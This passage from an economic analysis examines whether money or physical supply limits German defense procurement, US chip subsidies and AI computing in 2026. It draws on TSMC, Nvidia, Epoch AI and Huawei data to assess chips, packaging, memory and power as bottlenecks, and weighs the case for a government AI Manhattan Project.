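By the end of 2023, however, officials had put about two thirds of the fund under contract. Roughly €60 billion of the unspent balance was therefore committed to goods that manufacturers had not yet made. Slow contracting could explain only the remaining third of the fund, and officials had planned to commit some of that later anyway.

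The first year's delay was mainly administrative. Germany's procurement office had spent decades buying in small quantities, and any contract above €25 million needs the approval of parliament's budget committee. A July 2022 law relaxed some procurement rules for military equipment. Delay also reduces what a fixed fund can buy when prices rise, and the European Court of Auditors notes that defense prices often rise faster than others. If prices rise 5 percent a year, a fund left unspent for two years loses about 9 percent of its purchasing power.

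Germany moved fastest when it bought existing equipment. In December 2022, less than ten months after Scholz's speech, the budget committee approved the purchase of 35 American F-35 fighters, which required no new design or competition. But the manufacturer had other customers waiting, and the first deliveries were set for 2026. Faster approval gave Germany an earlier place in the queue but did not speed up production.

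The fund had no overall target for physical output comparable to 100,000 shells a month, which makes its performance hard to judge.

### Chip factories

American chip subsidies ran into both kinds of limit. In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion for chip factories. The Commerce Department had to create an office, hire people who understood the industry and negotiate with each company. It signed its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the act passed, and had completed about $33 billion of awards by January 2025. It paid companies as they reached construction and production milestones, so the payments would come even later.

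Spending on building electronics factories in the United States nearly quadrupled between the start of 2022 and mid-2023, before the department had announced any awards. One reason is that the act also created a 25 percent tax credit, which companies could count on without negotiating. Many probably expected to win an award as well. A government with few skilled negotiators can sometimes move faster with such a credit, though it will also subsidize some factories that companies would have built anyway.

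Building the factories took skilled labor. The Taiwanese company TSMC started building its first large plant in Arizona in 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the date to 2025, saying it could not find enough people with the expertise to install the equipment, and sought to bring in workers from Taiwan. Local construction unions disputed this and accused the company of using the delay as an excuse to hire cheaper foreign labor. The plant began volume production in late 2024 after all. Starting construction in 2021 seems to have mattered more than the federal award, which the department did not complete until November 2024.

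In October 2024 Congress also exempted many subsidized chip projects from federal environmental review. Several of the largest plants were already well under way, so the exemption came too late to save them much time.

Intel's plant in Ohio fits neither kind of limit. The company first planned to begin production there in 2025, but in February 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031, saying it wanted to match construction to demand and manage its spending. That August the government exchanged Intel's unpaid awards for shares in the company and paid it $5.7 billion without waiting for the original milestones, but the Ohio plant still needed customers for its chips.

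## Chips, factories and power: the supply limits on AI computing in 2026

While Intel's Ohio plant lacked customers, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had more customers than it could supply. It had nearly 20 factories under construction. At the end of September 2026 it held about $126 billion in cash and securities, roughly twice what it planned to invest that year, according to *台积电法说会*, Zhang's Chinese account of its October call with investors. Lack of money was clearly not limiting its output, although fear of losing money may have kept it from building sooner.

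### From the data center back to the machine tool

An AI data center is one or more buildings filled with thousands of processors that train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these processors and pays TSMC to make them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes the parts of these processors in its 2026 study of Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer. A logic die, which is a flat piece of silicon, does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the die store data and feed it to the die very quickly. Both sit on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine wires that connect them. The industry calls assembling these parts advanced packaging.

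Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These proportions are fixed, as they were for turbines and steel in the earlier shipbuilding example, so a shortage of the packaging that joins the parts can leave dies and memory unused.

A chip factory, or fab, prints many dies at once on a wafer, which is a disc of silicon. The industry names each generation of manufacturing in nanometers, and a smaller number generally means more computing fits in the same area. The most advanced fabs print with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

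Finished chips need electricity. In a 2024 forecast of AI's growth, Epoch AI estimated that an H100, the chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,700 watts with its share of cooling and other equipment. A data center can get this power from its own gas turbines, or from the grid if the grid operator approves a connection. The data center also needs transformers to change the voltage and electricians to install the equipment.

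### Processors, packaging and memory

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, after selling 4.5 million in 2025. Nvidia's revenue is growing much faster than its chip output. In November it reported quarterly data center revenue of $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier. The chip and revenue figures cover different periods, but much of the revenue growth evidently comes from more powerful and more expensive products.

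Nvidia reserves its supplies years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The goods Nvidia sold in the third quarter of fiscal 2027 cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, the commitments would cover more than three years of purchases, or less if sales keep growing. Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent in the next quarter. Its inputs may be getting more expensive, though a product launch can also lower the margin.

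Packaging seems to have been the main bottleneck in mid-2026. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in July that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed a competing packaging technology, because customers who could package their chips elsewhere would buy more wafers from TSMC. Companies rarely welcome competitors, so the shortage was probably real.

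Packaging brought in just over 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025. The company planned to spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 investment budget on packaging, testing, mask making and a few other items combined. This fairly small part of the business was delaying much more expensive dies.

The shortage of memory has shown up mainly in prices. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory maker's gross margin of 86 percent, when TSMC's was about 68 percent. HBM consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and computers, so AI chips compete with those products for factory capacity. In January Wei expected unit sales of phones and personal computers to barely grow because of higher memory prices. In July he told investors that rising component prices were hurting consumer markets. AI data centers have probably taken some memory that would otherwise have gone into consumer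 devices such as laptops.

TSMC has been slower to raise prices. Wei said the company would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive it. Instead, TSMC and its customers work out how many wafers to use for each kind of processor. Customers wait in a queue, as steel buyers did under wartime price controls, but a private company manages it. This restraint may not last. In *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, Chen (2026) reports that people in the supply chain heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly in October.

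### Wafers, fabs and tools

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). TSMC's total manufacturing capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 percent a year (Park 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*, a Korean news story on the October call).

Both can be true because each new generation of chips does more computing per wafer, and because AI has taken over capacity that used to serve other products. TSMC, for example, has been converting 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips and getting more wafers out of existing fabs. But AI can take only so much capacity from other products. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, already brought in 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it took over all the rest, it would grow by less than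 half. After that, growth would have to come from better chips and new fabs.

TSMC is adding four fabs for 3-nanometer chips. Zhang gives the dates when the company expects them to reach volume production.

| 3-nanometer fab | Expected volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |
| Tainan, additional fab announced in October 2026 | First half of 2028 |

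TSMC also expects its yearly capacity for 2-nanometer chips, the newest generation, to more than double in 2027, but it told investors that supply would be tighter that year than in 2026, according to Park. However, *台积电季度净利润创新高* (Zheng, 2026) quotes Wei as saying that he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded.

Chipmaking tools may become the next bottleneck. In July TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion. An analyst on that month's call noted that ASML had just announced plans to add capacity for extreme ultraviolet machines, but not until 2028. In October Huang acknowledged that tools were in short supply, though he said TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers well in advance.

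At the October call, TSMC raised its 2026 sales growth forecast from slightly above 40 percent to 44 percent but left its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, as Focus Taiwan reports in *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). With less than three months left, a larger budget would probably have brought in few extra machines by the end of the year.

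### Turbines, transformers and the grid

GE Vernova, an American maker of power equipment, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The backlog equals about a tenth of all US generating capacity, though data centers are only some of the buyers.

The wait for a large power transformer is also long, averaging 128 weeks (about two and a half years) in mid-2025, according to the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie.

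A new power plant then has to connect to the grid. American power projects waiting for a connection total nearly twice the country's installed capacity at the end of 2024, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. The newspaper also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centers will be 44 GW short of power between 2025 and 2028.

If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, together they would need about 12 GW. A shortfall of 44 GW would then leave almost four years of chip production at that rate without power, even if every chip went to the United States. Buyers would presumably have stopped ordering chips if so many were going to sit idle, so the estimate is more useful as a measure of how much power data center companies have to find outside the usual channels.

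Companies have a strong reason to find power for their chips, because the chips cost more than the infrastructure that powers them. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch expected this infrastructure to cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030. If a company had to pay twice the usual price for it, the combined bill for chips and power would rise by only about 29 percent. Paying this can make sense if the alternative is to leave the chips in a warehouse. Companies can build generators at the site or contract for the output of an existing plant. Amazon has a contract for up to 960 megawatts (MW) from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, though two utilities challenged the arrangement because they thought it avoided shared grid costs. Contracts with existing plants only move electricity from other customers to data centers.

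Chip factories also need a lot of power. When an analyst asked Wei in January about electricity for data centers, he said his first worry was having enough in Taiwan.

### Why order books overstate need

Wei does not take his customers' forecasts at face value. In July he said he believed each of them was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." Suppose three cloud companies are competing for a market that will need 100 chips, and each expects to win half of it. Each honestly orders 50, so the chipmaker receives orders for 150.

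Shortages inflate orders further, as they did with metals in 1942. A buyer may order the same part from two suppliers, planning to cancel the slower order. A power developer may pay to reserve a turbine before it has a site or a customer. Developers also apply for grid connections at several sites when they intend to build at one, which helps explain why the American queue is so long. The queue contains about twice as many power plants as the country already has, and hardly anyone expects them all to be built.

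Still, a shortage can be real even when orders are inflated. TSMC makes its own estimate of demand, talks to the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips, and has sent teams to check how quickly American data centers are being built and whether they will have power. According to Park, TSMC found that demand exceeded supply even after allowing for power supply and its customers' finances. The company has an interest in saying so, particularly since chip shares were falling that day. But it was spending more than $60 billion of its own money in 2026 on the assumption that the demand was real.

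A manufacturer that builds enough capacity to fill every order may end up with factories it cannot use. In January Wei told investors he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real and that investing carelessly would be a "big disaster" for TSMC (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

Building cautiously can make financial sense for a chipmaker. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and earns $5 billion a year when it is full, so the company needs four years to recover its money. If demand collapses after two, the company has lost $10 billion. If it never builds the fab, it gives up some profit. But its existing fabs stay full and it can charge more for what they make, so buyers bear most of the cost of the shortage.

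Competition gives TSMC a reason to build more. In July an analyst reminded Wei that a market leader that leaves its customers short for long may lose them to rivals. TSMC had planned in January to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and it raised that budget by about 15 percent during the year. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected an average of $75 billion for 2027.

In July TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion, but its chief executive, C.C. Wei, refused to give a schedule because the pace would depend on the market. Like an authorization act without an appropriation, the announcement did not commit the company to spend a particular amount in any year.

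### Epoch's estimate of lead times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that AI computing would soon grow more slowly, partly because larger projects take longer to complete. It estimated how long a company has to wait at each scale of investment.

| Investment in computing | What the company has to wait for | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
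| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced fab | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, a range of four tenfold increases. Epoch therefore estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year, though a later passage in the same analysis implies eight months.

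The estimate matters because Epoch expects investors to pay for one round of computing, see how much the resulting AI earns, and then decide on the next. If each round takes longer, growth slows. Epoch put OpenAI's computing at a little over $15 billion in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch expects this around 2035.

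A delay of five years is plausible even though going from $15 billion to a trillion is less than two tenfold increases, because the delays accumulate. Growing 2.2-fold is about a third of the way to growing tenfold (three such rounds multiply the total by about ten), so each round takes about four months longer than the one before. OpenAI needs between five and six rounds to reach a trillion dollars. If the first takes a year, together they take a little over nine years, which gives a date close to Epoch's.

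A long lead time delays each project, but it slows growth only if investors wait for the results of one round before they pay for the next. In 2026 they mostly did not wait. TSMC was building nearly 20 factories at once, and Nvidia had committed itself to years of purchases. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 2.1-fold in a year, close to the growth rate that Epoch expected to decline. Starting new projects before earlier ones finish means companies have to bet much larger sums before they know whether their earlier investments paid off. One year of fast growth is also weak evidence about the later 2020s, because most of the computing delivered in 2026 came from decisions made earlier.

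Lead times vary widely. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, while a typical project takes one to two years. TSMC announced its additional Tainan fab in October 2026 and expects volume production within about 20 months, compared with Epoch's figure of four to five years for a new fab. TSMC already had the manufacturing process and experienced staff nearby, and it may have started preparing before the announcement. Wei's figure of more than five years also covers developing the technology and the product. In Arizona, TSMC had finished the building for its second fab by January 2026 but does not expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027, so installing and adjusting the tools alone takes about a year and a half.

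Epoch's figures may also be too low in some cases because they leave out the time needed to train workers. TSMC's first Arizona plant had a shortage of people who could install equipment, which suggests that training time can matter. A country building many data centers at once could similarly run short of electricians.

### Chips or power first?

Epoch's 2024 forecast examined whether AI training could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It expected power to become the limit first, then chip manufacturing capacity. It estimated that in 2030 American power supplies would allow a single training run of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that chip supplies would allow 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰, but these ranges overlap, so the order was uncertain.

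In 2026 chips seem to have been the tighter limit for the largest buyers. One cloud company told Wei that it had arranged its power five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck." According to Zhang, TSMC's teams in the United States reported in October that cloud companies were well prepared.

Some of this evidence is weak because it comes from TSMC's account of what its customers said, and cloud companies that want more chips have an incentive to assure TSMC that they can use them. It is also hard to believe that anyone in 2020 or 2021 planned enough power for the AI boom that followed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power.

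Seeing which inputs sit unused would settle whether power or chips are the bottleneck. A power shortage would leave chips piling up in warehouses, while a chip shortage would leave finished buildings with working power connections partly empty. TSMC says it checks data centers for chips left idle by a lack of power and has not found this on a large scale, though Nadella described it happening at one company. Both accounts can be true, since power can limit some sites while chips limit the industry as a whole.

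Epoch could still be right about 2030. TSMC plans to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, and ASML plans to make more machines in 2028, but a company that orders a turbine from GE Vernova now may not receive it until 2031. Chips could therefore become easier to get while power becomes harder. Epoch thought a buyer willing to pay for new power plants could get much more electricity with three to five years' notice. Counting from the end of 2026, that means between late 2029 and late 2031.

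### China, where power waits for chips

Electricity is less of a constraint in China. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of the country's power supply that could help it narrow the gap in AI. The Daily Star cites a consultancy's forecast that, in one year, Chinese data centers will use 479 terawatt-hours and renewable sources will produce 5,500, or 40 percent of the country's electricity. Data centers would therefore use about 3.5 percent of that electricity.

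Chips are much scarcer in China. The United States restricts sales there of advanced chips, HBM and the tools to make them. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. But Huawei's chips are much weaker, so Epoch puts their total output at 880,000 H100-equivalents, meaning they could do as much computing as that many Nvidia H100 chips. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

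Epoch identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei's bottleneck in 2026. Its estimate of the company's memory sources shows that Huawei is working hard to get around this limit.

| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
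| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About one chip in six uses Chinese HBM. Half use another kind of memory, much as the Manhattan District used silver when copper was unavailable. Huawei reserves these chips for the first stage of answering a user's request, which requires a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data, so slower memory matters less. Epoch assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026.

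Huawei also makes up for weak chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that it outperforms a leading Nvidia system but uses about four times as much power. That trade-off makes sense where electricity is cheap, and the article puts the price in some Chinese regions at $56 per megawatt-hour in 2025, compared with a national average of about $91 in 2022. But the approach works only if there are enough of the weaker chips. In September 2026, Huawei gave up plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

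Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Computing equipment turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so they counted the rooftop cooling units and calculated how much heat these could remove. Four finished buildings had enough cooling for 286 MW of computing equipment. By August, the images showed cooling fans turning on three of them, so those three were running.

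They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger held about 113,000 chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the highest figure is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Of the other Chinese data centers Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

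The three running buildings use about 170 MW for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent before cooling, while an actual H100 needs about 1.7 kilowatts including cooling. Huawei's equipment therefore uses more power per unit of computing than a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022.

Construction has not been especially fast, despite abundant power. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running in June 2025. Later buildings have taken about two years from the start of work on the shell to full operation, which is at the upper end of Epoch's range for a typical data center. As of August 2026, only one new building was under construction, and Epoch expects it to open in early 2028.

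One data center is limited evidence about a whole country. Huawei may prefer to spread its chips over many sites, and Horinger had received only about 11 percent of all Ascend 910C chips sold by August. Estimates of national output and Huawei's decision to stop exporting are stronger evidence that chips are what China lacks.

Part of that limit is a legal one that the American government could relax. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In November, Nvidia assumed no sales of AI processors to Chinese data centers in its forecast for the next quarter.

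Without imports, more money for Chinese memory factories would help only gradually. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and expects that multiple to fall to 11 by 2028. By then, Huawei's weaker chips will start to limit its computing output more than its memory supply does. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China will make for it in 2028, its computing output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

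## Would money or supply limit a crash AI program?

A government that wanted a very large AI project could gather computers that companies already use or pay industry to build more. Gathering existing computers would depend mostly on law and politics, while building more would run into the shortages of chip packaging, memory, tools and power equipment that were already holding companies back in 2026.

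Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing and its largest company uses 20. If the government gives all 100 to one project, that project has five times as much computing as the company had, but the country's total hasn't changed. If the government wants a 100-unit project and also wants companies to keep what they have, industry has to build another 100 units.

### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

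In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI. The following July, Epoch AI's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho 2025) estimated what such a program could achieve by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho assumed ample money and political support because they wanted to know what the physical limits would allow. Their project would pool private computers and spend a share of national output similar to the Manhattan Project's or Apollo's.

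Their main calculation has three steps:

1. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) at its peak, and NASA about 0.8 percent during Apollo. In 2025 those shares came to $122 billion and $244 billion a year.
2. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware. At first each dollar buys about 22 billion operations per second, as it did with an H100 chip, and this improves by 30 percent a year.
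3. The project uses all this hardware for one 100-day training run. The chips reach 40 percent of their theoretical speed, but a less precise number format doubles that speed.

This gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho also made an estimate by projecting Nvidia's sales. American buyers already had about $99 billion of AI hardware, after depreciation, and on past trends would spend about $230 billion a year on more. Together, this hardware came to 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

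The two methods agree because an Apollo-sized budget happened to be about as large as the total US spending on Nvidia hardware that Berg and Ho projected. A government could therefore reach their figure by taking over everything American companies were going to buy. If it instead spent $244 billion on top of private purchases, American demand would roughly double, and the government could not count on paying 2025 prices. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out "substantial price effects" and the possibility of a war over Taiwan. Their estimate is much more useful for a project that pools the computers companies would have bought anyway than for one that buys additional computers.

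They estimate that just gathering computing power would give the project four to five times as much as the largest existing project. Computing for the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so this increase would equal about a year of growth, half of the two years they expected the full project to gain.

The more concentrated the AI industry becomes, the less a project would gain by pooling the industry's computers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that OpenAI used about 5 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2024 and projects that it will use 20 percent by the end of 2027. By these figures, a project that pooled all the world's AI computers would have had 20 times OpenAI's computing at the end of 2024, but would have only 5 times as much at the end of 2027.

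Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. They estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), or about 270 watts each. Dean expected data centers to need 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, which would bring the total to about 15 GW. Similarly, if the 23 million H100-equivalents Nvidia produces in 2026 need about 12 GW, 27 million would need about 14 GW. Berg and Ho list 40 percent utilization among their power assumptions, which may explain the difference. A chip running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed still draws most of its power, so it would be a mistake to reduce the power estimate in proportion.

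The difference between 7.4 and 14 GW matters because Berg and Ho concluded that power would not be much of an obstacle. Developers had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but not 14. Berg and Ho also considered expanding a site at Homer City, Pennsylvania, where developers planned 4.5 GW, by drawing on nearby power plants. Reaching 7.4 GW there would take about 6 percent of the state's generating capacity, while 14 GW would take about 20 percent. The government could spread the project over several sites, though. Berg and Ho chose a single site because it was the hardest case.

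### How private spending compares

By 2026 an Apollo-scale budget was no longer large by the industry's standards. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX planned to invest up to $828 billion that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Berg and Ho's Apollo-scale budget of $122 billion to $244 billion is 15 to 29 percent of that. The first four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier by Fitzgerald's calculation (2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts their total for the year at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years before.

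These totals include things a national project would not buy, such as Amazon's warehouses and SpaceX's rockets. Even so, private companies were spending several times as much on AI as the United States would if it spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

The hardware estimate of 27 million H100-equivalents is about 14 months of Nvidia's output at its 2026 rate. Some of that output goes to other countries, and many of the chips are already serving customers, but a government that could gather enough of them would not need an Apollo-sized budget to buy new ones.

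### The supply argument

The case that supply would limit a program to add computers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Private buyers already bid for all the leading AI hardware that factories can make.
2. The plants and tools now in place or on order largely determine output for the next two or three years.
3. New government money would therefore mostly move chips from one user to another.

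Suppose companies spend 100 on 100 chips. A state buyer then spends another 50, raising total spending by half, while the companies keep spending 100. The table shows the effects on prices and private buyers in the constant-elasticity model.

| Supply elasticity | Price per chip | Total chips | Chips for companies | Chips for the state | Additional chips made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.38 | 108 | 72 | 36 | 8 |
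| 1 | 1.22 | 122 | 82 | 41 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 131 | 87 | 44 | 31 |

At a supply elasticity of 0.25, output rises by about 8 percent and prices by 38 percent, and companies get 28 percent fewer chips. For every 100 chips industry made before, the state gets 36, but industry makes only 8 more. At an elasticity of 2, output rises by 31 percent, and most of the state's chips are additional.

Raising the five companies' 2026 spending by half would cost about $414 billion a year. That is about 1.4 percent of GDP, using Berg and Ho's GDP figure, or 1.7 times Apollo's peak share.

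The example assumes that companies do not respond by spending more. If they increased their spending by a fifth to protect their share, then at an elasticity of 0.25 prices would rise by 53 percent and the state would get only 33 chips. The example also assumes that prices are free to rise. TSMC has been charging less than its customers would probably pay, so a state buyer paying TSMC's prices might have to wait in the queue and get no chips that year.

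### Do private buyers already take everything?

The evidence for the first premise is strong for AI chips. In March, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) reported that demand for AI capacity still exceeded supply at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. Two months later the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found that companies planning to expand consistently named chip manufacturing capacity as their bottleneck. CNAS (2026) quotes an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, saying that TSMC was hitting its production limits. In October, Microsoft lowered its planned investment for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering computing capacity late, according to Fitzgerald.

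But TSMC's most advanced factories also make chips for phones, personal computers and other products. A government could try to move some of that capacity to AI chips, which would increase their supply without new factories.

A few years ago, AI chips could still take over a great deal of chipmaking capacity from other products. Dean estimated that AI chips took up at most 3 percent of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. In 2024, Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* put AI's share of leading-edge production at probably less than 10 percent and treated the rest as room to grow. By late 2026, AI and other high-performance computing brought in about two thirds of TSMC's revenue, so private demand had used up much of that room before any government program began.

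Packaging is harder to borrow from other products than wafers or memory, because AI already uses most of the advanced kind.

### Is output already fixed?

The second premise is weaker, because factories have quickly expanded production of some of the scarcest inputs. Dean cites reports that advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory production lines each grew 2.5-fold between 2023 and 2024. He expected both to keep doubling each year, but reduced this to about 1.65-fold because each generation is harder to make. He expected a wafer shortage to become the main limit only after 2027, when growth in chip production would slow to about 1.25-fold a year.

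Output has since grown faster than Dean forecast, even though he accounted for the bottlenecks. He projected world production of 25 million H100-equivalents in 2026, while Epoch later estimated 23 million for Nvidia alone. If Nvidia still had about 60 percent of the market, as Dean estimated for 2024, the total would be around 38 million, about 50 percent more than he projected.

Companies also spent more than Dean expected. He projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centers worldwide in 2026, and five companies alone planned up to $828 billion, though not all of it for AI. The extra money may have brought some of the extra output, which would suggest that supply was fairly elastic over the 20 months after his forecast. But the comparison is rough, since chip designs may have improved more than he assumed.

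A government could try to speed up this expansion by guaranteeing purchases, since TSMC fears a collapse in demand and does not need a loan. In the earlier example, a company that builds a $20 billion fab loses $10 billion if demand collapses after two years. If the government promises to buy the fab's output for the next two years at $5 billion a year, the company recovers its cost. The government pays that $10 billion only if demand collapses, so with a 30 percent chance of collapse, the promise has an expected cost of $3 billion.

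A guarantee like this does more for the money than joining the queue for existing chips, but it works slowly. It could help within about two years where a company only has to install packaging equipment in a building it already has. For a new fab, it could take four or five years. If the toolmaker ASML cannot add capacity before 2028, the guarantee does little good unless it also covers ASML and its suppliers.

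American law makes large guarantees difficult. The Defense Production Act allows purchase commitments, loans and subsidies to expand domestic industry. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), purchase commitments and subsidies above $50 million for one industrial shortfall require an act of Congress. The $10 billion promise in the example is 200 times that limit. The fund that pays for this assistance can carry over only $750 million of uncommitted money each year, less than the five companies invest in a day.

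A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would raise the threshold to $100 million and drop the need for a separate act. It would also raise the limit on the fund to $2 billion and extend the law to 2031. As of August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

Until Congress passes something similar, the Defense Production Act is a weak basis for long-term purchase commitments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), the previous extension ran only from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Agencies kept using the act that autumn, so most of its powers evidently outlasted that date. But a chipmaker deciding whether to build a fab needs to know what the government will buy in 2032.

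Direct subsidies are another way to add factories. By January 2025 the CHIPS Act had provided $30.7 billion in awards and $5.5 billion in loans for 40 commercial fab projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The awards equal about half of what TSMC planned to invest in 2026.

Faster permits cost much less. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (White House, 2025), a July executive order, aims to shorten federal reviews. In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced that the government would use Defense Production Act money to expand transmission capacity faster in two states (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026). These measures help a developer who has the equipment and is waiting for approval or a grid connection. If the developer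 is still waiting for a turbine, a quicker permit won't speed up its delivery.

Regulation still accounts for some of the delay in building American data centers, but easing it would no longer be enough, because the queue for gas turbines stretches to 2031. In 2024, before the queue grew that long, Situational Awareness called the barriers to building enough data centers "entirely self-made" and expected that companies could build gas plants in about two years.

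### Priority ratings for AI hardware

The US government can also move to the front of the queue by putting a priority rating on its order, which the Defense Production Act allows when "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." If the Department of Defense placed a rated order with Nvidia for 500,000 chips, about a month's output at Nvidia's 2026 rate, other customers would wait about a month longer.

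This would give the government chips quickly without a bidding war, but it would not increase the number of chips Nvidia has to sell. To increase the total, the rating would have to affect production at TSMC in Taiwan and at the memory makers in South Korea, and American law cannot compel priority in either country. According to a 2025 copy of the regulation published by CustomsMobile, the Pentagon can request priority delivery under arrangements with certain countries. These include South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where ASML is based, but not Taiwan.

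The government has more control over where finished chips go. Nvidia, Google and Broadcom are American companies, and they decide which customers get the chips that TSMC makes for them. Ratings are therefore a good way to move AI chips between American users, but they would do little to get TSMC to make more.

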